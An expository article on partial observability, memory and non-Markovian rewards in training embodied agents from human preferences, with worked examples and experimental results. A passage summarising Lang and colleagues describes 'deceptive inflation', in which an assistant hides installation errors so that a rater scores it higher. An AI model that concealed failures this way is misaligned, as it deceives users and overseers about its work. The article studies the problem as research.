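# Partial observability and memory in rewarding embodied agents

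## What the agent, the rater and the reward model each see

An embodied agent is a program that acts through a body, such as a video game character, an avatar in a virtual world or a physical robot. Developers train many such agents on human judgment. A person, the rater, watches recordings of the agent's behavior and marks which behavior is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and the agent then trains on the reward model's scores. This works best when the agent, rater and reward model all have the same information about what happened, but with embodied agents they usually don't. The agent may have been moving through its world for minutes, while the rater gets a clip of a few seconds, perhaps from another camera, and the reward model gets a handful of frames.

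### States, observations and beliefs

The vocabulary for this problem comes from research on planning under uncertainty, which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought into artificial intelligence from operations research. The *state* is everything about the world at one moment that matters for what happens next. An *observation* is the part of the state that a given observer receives at that moment, sometimes with errors. *Partial observability* means that the observation does not determine the state.

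"Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains" opens with the example of a robot in a large office building. To the robot, a corridor sometimes looks like a corner, and a T-junction like an L-junction. It might be almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but unable to tell which from where it stands. A robot that reacts only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. To do better, it needs its *history*, the sequence of its observations and actions so far.

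Histories grow without limit, so planners often replace them with a *belief*, a probability distribution over what may be true given what the observer has seen. A properly computed belief keeps everything in the past that bears on the current state. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares that look alike except for the third, which is the goal. The agent can step east or west, and one time in ten it moves the wrong way. At the start it is equally likely to be on any of the three ordinary squares. It steps east and does not see the goal, so the probabilities for squares one, two and four become 10%, 45% and 45%. After it steps east again and still does not see the goal, they become 10%, 16% and 74%. The agent is now fairly confident that it is on square four, even though the ordinary squares look alike, because it kept track of its moves.

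The same definitions apply to a rater, whose observations are the frames of the clip and who has to form some belief about the rest. They apply to a reward model's input as well. The technical name for the trouble is *aliasing*: two situations look the same now but call for different actions or rewards. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, spell out what aliasing does to a reward model. Two histories can end in the same observation and still support different beliefs. The reward to expect is an average over the belief,

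$$r_b(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a),$$

where $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in that state. So the two histories can deserve different rewards, and a reward model that reads only the current observation has to score them the same. Giving the reward model beliefs as input removes this limit in principle. In practice someone has to compute the beliefs from a learned model of the world, and errors in that model carry through to the reward.

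### From comparisons to a trained agent

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled training on comparisons up to modern neural networks, and later work largely keeps its three steps.

1. The rater compares. The full record of one attempt is a *trajectory*, and a short stretch cut from it is a *segment*, or clip. The rater watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declares them impossible to compare. In the 2017 experiments the clips lasted one to two seconds and contractors answered in three to five.
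2. The researchers fit the reward model. It assigns a number to each moment of a clip, and the sum of those numbers is the clip's *return*. Fitting means adjusting the model until its returns predict the raters' choices.
3. The agent trains by trial and error to collect as much predicted reward as it can. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reward model scored the rest, so its mistakes reach the agent far more often than any single rater's do.

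The link between a return and a choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it in terms of latent strengths: every item has a positive strength, observed choices reflect those strengths with noise, and the strength is the exponential of a score. For clips A and B with returns $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that the rater prefers A is

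$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a return of 2.0 and B a return of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the formula converts to an 82% chance of A winning. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both returns leaves the probability unchanged, and equal returns always give 50%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random one time in ten, which would lower the 82% to about 79%. Elo ratings in chess are based on the same idea, with the gap between two players' points used to predict who wins.

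The rater's choice in this formula depends on what the rater saw, and the returns depend on the reward model's input, which may be different. Christiano and colleagues touched on this issue in a footnote. Their reward depended on the current observation and action or, in Atari games, on the last four observations. For partially observable worlds in general, they suggested using a recurrent network to compute a reward from the whole sequence of observations. A recurrent network is a neural network that carries information forward from step to step.

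### Lava in the left tunnel

In a hypothetical game, an agent has to cross a cave. At a fork, a short tunnel leads left and a long one leads right, and the game repositions the lava for every attempt. At 0:40 the agent looks left and sees lava blocking the short tunnel. It returns to the fork later and takes the long tunnel at 2:10. The rater sees only a clip from 2:05 to 2:15, in which the agent walks up to the fork and turns right. In a second trajectory, the agent never looks left but also turns right at 2:10, and the rater sees an identical clip.

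Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detour is worth +1 if lava blocks the left tunnel, −1 if the tunnel is open and the agent wasted its time, and that a clip of the agent standing still is worth 0. A rater who knew about the lava would prefer the detour to standing still with probability 73%. A rater who has only the clip has to guess. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this guess by assuming that the rater forms a belief about what happened and compares expected returns under that belief, using the same formula as before. If our rater thinks there is a 30% chance of lava, the detour is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, and the probability of preferring it drops to 40%, so a sound decision loses more comparisons than it wins. The thoughtless detour in the second trajectory gets the same 40%, and hiring more raters would only measure that figure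 more precisely.

Here the agent has information that the rater lacks. Lang and colleagues study an extreme version, in which the agent receives the full state and the human receives only observations. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. When no error appears, the user cannot tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. If the user interprets the clean log favorably, training rewards hiding errors. They call this deceptive inflation, meaning behavior that makes the rater overestimate how well the agent did. In the lava example, the rater instead underestimates the agent.

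However, the agent's advantage lasts only as long as its memory. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent trained in the commercial game *Bleeding Edge* with a context window (the stretch of past input that a model can read at once) of 32 frames, or about three seconds. The frames showing the lava would have left such an agent's context window long before 2:10.

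The rater can also see more than the agent. Suppose the rater has an overhead map showing that the lava drained away at 1:30. This is *privileged information*, available to the rater but not to the agent. The rater marks the detour down and is right about the outcome, although nothing the agent had seen suggested that the tunnel was open. Such ratings can still be useful, because over many attempts an agent could learn from them to look left again before taking a long detour.

 

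In Kaelbling and colleagues' framework, every action, whether looking or moving, both changes the world and yields information. Jelley and colleagues rated their agent using more information than the agent had. A rule ranked its trajectories by which of three launch pads the agent reached and how quickly, while the agent worked from pixels alone.

A rater who watches the whole recording sees the lava at 0:40 and rightly prefers the first trajectory to the second. The agent has this information too, but the reward model receives only the frames around the fork. Those frames are identical in both trajectories, so the model assigns them equal returns and predicts 50%, however many correct labels the researchers collect. Only a different input, or a memory that reaches back to 0:40, would help. Researchers choose what a reward model receives. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*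 (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods whose inputs range from single observations to complete recordings and synchronized cameras, and sometimes include the robot's joint readings or the simulator's state.

The second trajectory is harder to judge. The agent never looked left and no camera pointed there, so nobody saw whether lava blocked the tunnel. Settling the question would take another camera, the game's internal log, or an agent that turns its head. A longer clip or a reward model with perfect memory would not help. Without one of the missing sources, the right answer is that the clip does not show enough. The raters in the 2017 experiments could at least set a pair aside as incomparable. When Liang and colleagues tested 27 automatic evaluators on robot videos, none of them signaled that the decisive view was missing.

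### Why text is easier, and when it isn't

Chatbot training uses the same three steps with much less of this trouble. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe how they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They had a team of about 40 contractors compare replies to the same prompt, then trained a reward model to predict which reply the contractors would prefer. The rater and the reward model normally read the same prompt and the same reply. Raters still make mistakes because they are in a hurry or do not know the subject, but they can see the whole reply. Jelley and colleagues compare an agent's first observation to the prompt and its trajectory to the reply. The training procedure carries over well enough, but an embodied agent's rater and reward model do not necessarily see the same things.

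Even in plain conversation, the text doesn't fully reveal the state. Zolnouri and Cayci count the user's goals, beliefs and mood as part of the state, and those show up in the text only indirectly. When the agent uses tools, raters can miss even more. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT can read web pages that its users never see, yet those users still give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Agents via Planning* that a judge who reads only the final answer can miss that it contradicts what the tool returned.

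One remedy is to show raters everything. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of reward models for agents that operate computers, three annotators independently judged each trajectory after reading every screenshot, thought and action. Longer records make this more work. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), Liang, Liu and colleagues annotated 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents. The average run had 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (word fragments), and roughly three quarters of it was material that the tools had returned. To keep the job manageable, they had a language model first propose where the error might lie, and annotators then checked, corrected or discarded its proposals. The study also excluded models that hide their intermediate reasoning, because even a complete transcript would leave a gap.

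Automatic judges are also less accurate on long inputs. In tests by Wang and colleagues, accuracy held fairly steady below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than a coin toss, even though they had the full record.

The difference between text and embodied behavior is therefore one of degree, though it is considerable. A transcript can hold every word a text agent received, and a rater can search it. The equivalent for a game agent is minutes of video that somebody has to watch, and it doesn't show anything that was outside every camera's view.

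### Kinds of evidence

Research on this mismatch relies on five kinds of evidence, each with different uses. Theory can prove that a failure must follow from stated assumptions about the rater, as Lang and colleagues do, but a proof doesn't show how often real raters fit those assumptions. Experiments with simulated raters replace the person with a program that labels clips using a known reward, so researchers can measure exactly how much harm a restricted view does. However, a program will not misread a scene the way a person does.

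*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's preferences shift with their beliefs about what the agent can do. Studies need human raters to produce findings like this, but ratings alone don't show what an agent trained on them would do.

Tests of vision-language reward models, which build on models that read images or video together with text, use fixed recordings with known answers. These tests can isolate a single hidden event or missing camera, but they don't include an agent trying to raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Full training runs do, and they provide the only direct evidence of how the trained agent behaves. However, as Liang, Lin and colleagues observe, the result reflects the reward model, the learning algorithm and the control system together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

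## When a correct reward must depend on the past

In a grid game, the instruction is to fetch the key and then open the door. The key and the door are squares on the grid, and the game tracks only the agent's position. Stepping onto the door square should earn a reward of 1 if the agent has already visited the key square and 0 if it hasn't. No function of the agent's position can assign those rewards, because the position is the same in both cases.

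A *Markovian reward* depends only on the current state and action, $r(s,a)$. The reward in this game is *non-Markovian* because it also depends on what happened earlier, so it must be a function of the history, $r(h)$. The standard model for planning, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a Markovian reward. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that a Markovian reward is often a poor fit, because people frequently want to reward behavior that extends over time. A *non-Markovian reward decision process* keeps the rest of the MDP and lets the reward depend on the history. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, give the example of an emergency shutdown at a nuclear plant, where operators must carry out steps in a fixed order. They suspect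 that such tasks are more the norm than the exception.

Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state includes. If the state in the grid game also included whether the agent had been to the key, the same reward would be Markovian.

### The task, the camera and the rater

In the grid game, the task itself makes the reward depend on history, but a limited camera view can also make history necessary. Suppose a more elaborate game has an inventory, and the agent carries the key in a backpack. The full state now determines the correct reward for opening the door, but a frame showing the agent from behind does not reveal whether it has the key. As at the fork in the cave, the reward model needs either a better view, such as an inventory display, or the earlier frame in which the agent picked up the key.

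The past can also matter because it affects the rater. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti et al., 2024) models a person whose feedback depends on an internal state that nobody else observes, such as frustration, amusement or confidence that a text is leading to a point. This state changes as the person reads or watches. The person's satisfaction at step $h$ is $r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h)$, where $u_h$ is the internal state. A rater who has just watched an agent walk into three walls might judge the fourth collision more harshly than the first, even if the two look alike.

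Kausik and colleagues motivate this with neuroscience research and prove theorems about it, but they don't measure how far real ratings drift. The internal states they describe also build up within a single episode. If a rater becomes stricter after seeing a run of excellent clips of other attempts, the cause lies outside the trajectory, so a reward model with memory of the whole trajectory still can't predict the change. It would also need the order in which the rater saw the clips. Shuffling the clips is probably simpler, and it at least stops the drift from favoring one agent over another. Researchers also have to decide whether they want the reward model to reproduce the drift, a question that doesn't arise with the key.

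### An error that more data cannot remove

Aliasing puts a hard limit on a reward model that reads one frame at a time. Take a frame of the agent at the door, and suppose that identical frames deserve a reward of 1 half of the time and 0 the other half. The model has to give them all the same score, $c$. Its mean squared error on them is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0-c)^2 = \left(c-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

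The first term disappears at $c = 0.5$, but the second never does. So the best single score is 0.5, and the error can't fall below 0.25, however large the network or dataset is. More generally, if the correct reward for the frame is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the best score is $p$ and the minimum error is $p(1-p)$.

A low average error can hide this problem. If 4% of all frames are ambiguous in this way and the model scores the rest perfectly, its overall error is only 0.01, yet those few frames may decide whether the agent succeeded. The ambiguity also means that training will favor skipping the key, because the agent earns 0.5 at the door with or without it, and fetching it only adds time.

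The results in *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) show a similar problem. The reward model takes two camera images of a robot and a written goal, and returns a score. Krack and colleagues trained it on 24 simulated tasks and checked how often it ranked two moments correctly. Accuracy was above 80% when the true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a normalized scale, but it fell for larger gaps, which one would expect to be easier. They trace this to their data, in which a skilled controller gives way to random movement as soon as the task is solved. Two moments can then look almost the same but have very different rewards, for example just before and just after an object slips from the gripper. Part of this comes from limited visual precision rather than identical images, but a model that reads single moments has the same difficulty in either case.

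### Putting the history back

The simplest fix is to add a memory variable to the state. The grid game needs only one bit, $k$, which is 1 if the agent has visited the key square and 0 otherwise. The agent receives a reward of 1 for stepping onto the door square when $k = 1$, so the reward is Markovian over pairs of position and $k$.

Storing the entire history would also always work, but it requires far more states. With 10 positions, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are up to $40^{20}$, or about $10^{32}$, sequences of positions and actions, while the extra bit only raises the number of states from 10 to 20. For larger tasks, it can be hard to work out by hand which facts to store. *Rewarding Behaviors* therefore has the designer write the reward in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent is at the door and was at the key at some earlier time". An algorithm then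 constructs an equivalent MDP whose states include the necessary memory.

When nobody can observe the relevant fact, the memory has to store a belief. Suppose that picking up the key works 80% of the time and the camera doesn't show whether it worked. After one attempt, the probability that the agent has the key is 0.8, so the expected reward for opening the door is 0.8. If the agent then tries the lock and the door stays shut, the probability drops to zero. This is the belief state from Kaelbling and colleagues, applied to the reward.

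A *reward machine* organizes the memory in a different way. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe it as a finite state machine, meaning a device with a fixed, finite set of internal states and rules for moving between them. It reads events from the environment and outputs rewards. The key and the door need two internal states:

| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next machine state |
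|---|---|---:|---|
| No key | Agent reaches the key | 0 | Has key |
| No key | Agent reaches the door | 0 | No key |
| Has key | Agent reaches the key | 0 | Has key |
| Has key | Agent reaches the door | 1 | No key |

An agent that goes to the door, then the key, then the door again receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1. An agent that goes to the key and then visits the door twice receives 0, 1 and 0. Opening the door uses up the key, because otherwise the agent could step on and off the door square and collect 1 each time.

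Rewards can also depend on the past in longer tasks. In a treasure hunt designed by Rens and colleagues, an agent that gets a map, hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it to a jeweler receives 10, 70, 95 and 180 for the four steps. If it instead takes the map straight to the jeweler and then goes to the treasure, it receives 10 for the map and nothing for the jeweler or the treasure.

Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, prove that pairing each environment state with a machine state produces an ordinary MDP in which every strategy has the same expected value as in the original problem. Existing planning methods therefore apply without modification. To act optimally, an agent needs to remember only the machine's current state.

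Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, but with a fixed number of states they can't count without limit, and they need something else to recognize events. If a vision system misses the moment when the agent picks up the key, the machine stays in "No key" and withholds a reward the agent has earned. In Krack and colleagues' model, rewards depend only on the current moment. For longer tasks, they suggest that the user change the written goal over time, for example from "fetch the key" to "open the door". This amounts to a reward machine kept outside the model, and the user still has to notice when to switch.

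In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer the machine from demonstrations, so nobody has to write it by hand. In one of their grid worlds, an expert brings coffee to an office while avoiding decorations. An agent trained on the inferred reward earned 0.68 on average, while the expert, which they had deliberately made noisy, earned 0.55. They also cite earlier experiments in which agents often earned no reward when the method inferred a memoryless reward. Their method requires the number of machine states in advance, and the true machines had only three or four.

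The right history can be hard to find even with enough memory. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock that clicks at each digit only if all the digits so far are correct. If the lock has four digits with ten options each and the clicks are always audible, someone can open it in at most 40 tries by finding one digit at a time. If the only feedback comes at the end, it may take 10,000 tries. Kausik and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the number of tries when feedback arrives only at the end, which is a reason to also ask raters for judgments partway through a long trajectory.

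### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

If the state is held fixed, no Markovian reward can express some tasks. Suppose a robot patrols a hall and then a kitchen, turning the lamp in each room on or leaving it off. The task is to light exactly one of the two rooms, and the state includes only which room the robot is in. Leaving the kitchen dark has to score higher than lighting it if the robot lit the hall, and lower if it didn't. A Markovian reward gives each kitchen action the same score regardless of what happened in the hall, so it can't satisfy both conditions. Even if raters who watched whole patrols agreed perfectly on which were better, a reward model that adds up scores for separate moments couldn't fit their choices.

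The example has the same structure as one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). The paper considers three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing actions), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which is close to what preference comparisons supply. For each, it proves that there are tasks and environments for which no Markovian reward works. One of its examples is a grid world in which the agent may go in any direction as long as it always keeps to the same one.

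Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that construct a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. To see how common the failures are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no suitable reward existed for some of the sets. Random sets of policies aren't much like the tasks people choose, though, so we can't infer much about robots or games from the exact proportions.

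Later work narrows what the theorem implies. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), the 2021 result gives a counterexample for each kind of task but no general condition for which tasks will fail. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) observes that one counterexample relies on a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so being unable to express that preference hardly seems a loss. It also cites follow-up work that resolves a counterexample by constructing new states. The same approach works for the patrol robot, since a Markovian reward is enough once the state records whether the hall lamp is on. These tasks cannot be scored correctly from too small a state, which is all a reward model has when it reads one frame.

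### When shaping loses its guarantee

A reward of 1 at the door and 0 everywhere else gives an untrained agent very little to learn from. Developers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. The danger is that the agent comes to prefer the extras to the goal. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this by paying only for changes in a potential $\Phi$, a number that estimates how promising a state is:

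$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole attempt of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the best policy stays the best even if the potential is badly wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) lists this zero at the end as the only requirement on the potential when attempts have a finite length. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains the result by noting that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so their ranking doesn't change.

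This makes shaping attractive for imperfect reward models. Krack and colleagues kept the simulator's success signal as the main reward and used their image model as the potential. They concede, however, that the guarantee doesn't apply, because the theorem assumes the potential is a function of the state. An image shows only part of the state, so the model can give two different situations the same score. They add that the two cameras in their simulated tasks usually show the entire scene.

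The concession is broader than it needs to be. With a fixed camera and no noise, a given state always produces the same image, so a score computed from the image is still a function of the state and the bonuses cancel as before. The difficulty arises when the reward model and the agent have different information. If they use different cameras, two moments that look the same to the agent can have different potentials. The amount that shaping subtracts then varies within what the agent treats as one situation, so the single-decision argument no longer applies. A developer who uses the image score directly as the reward gets no cancellation, and the agent could earn reward by standing at the door without the key.

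Memory restores the guarantee that adding a potential-based reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) shows that this holds for a potential defined on beliefs when the agent also acts on beliefs. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a similar argument for a potential that depends on the history of visited states. Krack and colleagues say that an image-based reward can be theoretically sound if the model has a memory or receives the whole trajectory. Memory also makes the potential a better guide. A potential computed from single frames draws the agent toward the door whether or not it has the key, while one with memory can reward progress toward the key first.

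### The agent has to remember too

A correct reward that depends on history is of limited use to an agent that can't remember that history. *ECoMEM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as *memory-dependent* if two histories with the same instruction and the same current observation require different actions from an expert. Its example is pressing a button three times. The scene may look identical after the first and third presses, but the robot should continue after the first and stop after the third.

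Suppose a robot must press exactly three times, the scene looks the same before every press, and the attempt ends when the robot decides to stop. A policy without memory can only press with some fixed probability $p$ each time. It presses exactly three times with probability $p^3(1-p)$, which reaches a maximum of about 11% at $p = 0.75$. A reward model that counts presses perfectly can't raise that maximum. Kausik and colleagues show that memoryless policies can incur linear regret, meaning that the total shortfall against the best policy grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

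*Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in robots that learn by imitation. A card shown at the start gives the number of times to press a button, but later frames are consistent with either pressing again or stopping. A policy that reads only the current frame has to average over the two. Adding an external program to keep track of the task, without changing the policy's weights, raised the success rate on three tasks with a real robot arm from 25.7% to 57.1%.

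An agent can get around the limit if it can leave a visible trace of its past actions. For example, if a robot parks its arm in a different place after each press, the current frame shows how many presses it has made. Otherwise, the policy needs a memory longer than the three seconds available to the *Bleeding Edge* agent.

The agent and the reward model don't always need memory for the same tasks. If a robot has to deliver a parcel without crossing a flower bed, it should put the parcel down at the front door whichever route it took, but the reward depends on whether it crossed the flower bed. In the cave with the lava, the agent has to remember which tunnel was blocked, while a reward for reaching the far side quickly depends only on its final position and the elapsed time. When both need to remember the same facts, as with the key and the door, the developer can let them share a memory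 by giving the agent the reward machine's current state as an additional input.

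## Experiments with reward models that remember

A developer who already knows that the key matters can add the memory by hand. A reward model that learns from ratings has to use them to infer both what earns reward and what it needs to remember. Researchers can check whether it inferred this correctly only if they already know the answer, so in most of these experiments the rater is a program that follows a known rule.

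### Learning what to remember from total scores

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, trained reward models on whole trajectories labelled only with their returns, so no individual step had a score. This is a case of multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which labels belong to collections of items, called bags, rather than to the items themselves. Here each trajectory is a bag and its steps are the items. The simplest methods in that field ignore the order of the items, so they are unsuitable here, because a visit to the key only counts if it comes before the treasure.

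They assume that the rater's judgment follows this pattern:

$$G(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

$G(\xi)$ is the return of trajectory $\xi$, which has $T$ steps. The *hidden state* $h$ holds the information that the judgment depends on but the recorded state $s$ leaves out. The rule $\delta$ updates $h$ at every step. In the key-and-door game, $h$ is the bit $k$, and $\delta$ sets it to 1 when the agent reaches the key. The model has to learn $R$, $\delta$ and the starting value of $h$ by reducing the squared error in its predicted returns.

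The hidden state $h$ could also be a rater's mood, and the mathematics would be the same. However, the definition doesn't allow $h$ to affect what happens next in the environment, so it excludes a key that physically unlocks a door. In Early and colleagues' version of the game, the agent can enter the treasure zone with or without the key, and having the key only changes the reward it receives there.

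They compared four designs:

- The memoryless network scores each step separately and adds up the scores, as a standard Markovian reward model does.
- The return-predicting LSTM reads the steps in order and predicts the return from its final hidden state. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that learns what to keep and what to discard. To get a reward for one step, the researchers subtract the return predicted just before it from the return predicted just after it.
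- The reward-predicting LSTM outputs a reward at every step and sums them, so training adjusts the rewards directly.
- The skip-connected LSTM also passes the current step's features straight to the layers that compute the reward. Its hidden state then only needs to carry information about the past.

The five tasks differ in what the model has to remember. In the first four, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and the recorded state contains only its position. The fifth, Lunar Lander, is a standard test environment that has eight numbers in its state and lasts up to 500 steps.

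| Task | What earns reward | What the model must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | The treasure zone costs 1 per step up to step 50 and pays 1 per step afterwards | Elapsed time |
| Moving | Being inside a treasure zone that slides left and right | Elapsed time, which fixes where the zone is |
| Key | Being in the treasure zone after visiting the key zone | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | Being in the treasure zone, which pays more the longer the agent has charged | The charge level |
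| Lunar Lander | Staying on the landing pad for 50 steps, then taking off and hovering | Steps spent on the pad so far |

On the Key task, memory made a large difference. The table gives mean squared errors on held-out trajectories, averaged over ten repeats.

| Reward model | Error in return | Error in reward per step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Memoryless network | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Return-predicting LSTM | 0.360 | 0.010 |
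| Reward-predicting LSTM | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Skip-connected LSTM | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The square root of the squared error in the return, which gives the typical miss, was about 2.8 points for the memoryless network and 0.6 for the skip-connected LSTM. The return-predicting LSTM had the lowest return error, though its lead over the skip-connected one was well within the uncertainty of the measurements. Its error in the single-step rewards, which an agent trains on, was about ten times as large. So a model can predict how good a whole trajectory was without correctly identifying the steps that made it good.

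A preliminary test isolated the need for memory from other differences between the networks. The memoryless network predicted rewards well when each step's data included a switch's position. It failed when the data showed only the button presses that flipped the switch, so that the model had to track the position itself. It also failed on a dial that turned by varying amounts, where its return error was 5.489, compared with 0.121 for the skip-connected LSTM.

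Early and colleagues tested their models under favorable conditions. For each navigation task, they generated random trajectories and kept 5,000, limiting how many could share the same outcome. In the Key task, the agent reaches the treasure with the key in half of the trajectories, gets the key but not the treasure in a quarter, and never gets the key in the remaining quarter. Sorting trajectories this way requires already knowing the rule. They also limited the hidden state to two numbers because they knew two would be enough. On Lunar Lander, many models got stuck early in training, and the reported errors cover only the best five of ten. They chose those five by comparing predicted rewards with the true ones, which isn't possible when people supply the labels.

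### Sharing the memory with the agent

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards. At every step, these agents received their position and the reward model's hidden state as input. For comparison, the researchers trained some agents on the true reward with the true hidden state and others on the true reward alone. The agents with the true reward but no memory did poorly, much like the robot that has to press a button exactly three times.

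Of the learned models, the skip-connected LSTM produced the best agents overall. On Timer and Lunar Lander, its agents outperformed those with the true reward and the true hidden state. In Lunar Lander, the difference came mostly from the hovering stage. Agents trained with the skip-connected LSTM earned up to about 200 points for hovering, while agents trained with the other two LSTMs almost never earned any. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier for an agent to use, and that some errors in the predicted reward happened to guide it toward the goal. Relying on such errors would be risky, since they could just as easily guide an agent elsewhere.

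To imitate unreliable raters, they also swapped the labels of some trajectories. On the four navigation tasks, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the skip-connected LSTM did as badly as the memoryless network did with perfect labels. The one exception was the error in Timer's rewards, which noise affected erratically. These results are encouraging, but the swaps were random, so the test doesn't cover raters who make the same mistake every time, such as one whose camera never shows the key.

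### Preference Transformer

A person would struggle to assign an exact return to a trajectory. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) instead trained a reward model with memory on human comparisons of trajectory clips. Their model also drops the assumption that every moment of a clip counts equally toward the rater's choice.

A transformer is a neural network that computes, for each position in a sequence, a weighted mixture of information from other positions. This operation is called attention. With causal attention, step $t$ can draw only on steps up to $t$, so the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the past of the clip and not on its future. Another attention layer then reads the entire clip and assigns each step an importance weight $w_t$. The weights add up to 1, and the score of a clip with $H$ steps is

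$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t.$$

The scores of two clips then go into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the returns.

In an invented example, clip A shows a robot that falls at the end, and its three moments have rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and −3. Clip B has a reward of −1 throughout. With equal weights, A scores about −0.67 and B scores −1, so the model predicts a 58% probability that the rater picks A. If the fall gets a weight of 0.8 and the other two moments get 0.1 each, A scores −2.3 and the probability drops to 21%. In the examples that Kim and colleagues plotted, the weights spiked at events such as a robot turning toward its goal or flipping over.

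The agent receives $\hat r_t$ without the weight, because the weight depends on steps that haven't happened yet. The model computes $\hat r_t$ from the latest 100 steps, or three seconds, which is also the length of the clips that people compared. This memory is long enough for the model to detect that a robot has just fallen.

The researchers made the comparisons themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per dataset. This took at most ten minutes for most datasets and one to two hours for the others. The agents trained offline, from a fixed set of recordings, without making new attempts. Kim and colleagues tested their model against a memoryless network and their own version of the skip-connected LSTM, adapted to comparisons. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. The locomotion tasks use a hopping robot and a walking robot, and in the arm tasks a robot lifts a cube or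 moves a can. The figures for the arm tasks are success rates in percent. For the other tasks, 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an expert. Each figure averages four datasets with eight training runs each.

| Source of the agent's reward | AntMaze | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The benchmark's own reward | 58.79 | 84.37 | 78.56 |
| Memoryless network | 20.16 | 62.43 | 72.81 |
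| LSTM | 24.29 | 70.98 | 68.69 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.35 | 83.72 | 74.66 |

Preference Transformer led in all three groups and nearly matched the benchmark's own reward in locomotion, but it did not win on every dataset. On one cube-lifting dataset, for example, the memoryless network reached 91% and Preference Transformer about 87%.

It's harder to say how much of the gain comes from memory, because Preference Transformer differs from the memoryless network in its memory, importance weights and architecture. The LSTM, which adds memory without importance weights, does somewhat better than the memoryless network in AntMaze and locomotion, but worse on the robot arm. So memory alone doesn't seem to explain the large gain in AntMaze, although a better-trained LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

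A demonstration with the hopping robot provides clearer evidence for memory. The researchers wanted the robot to do two backflips in each jump, so the reward had to depend on how many times it had already rotated. After 300 comparisons, an agent trained with Preference Transformer could do the double backflip, but one trained with a memoryless reward failed to learn it.

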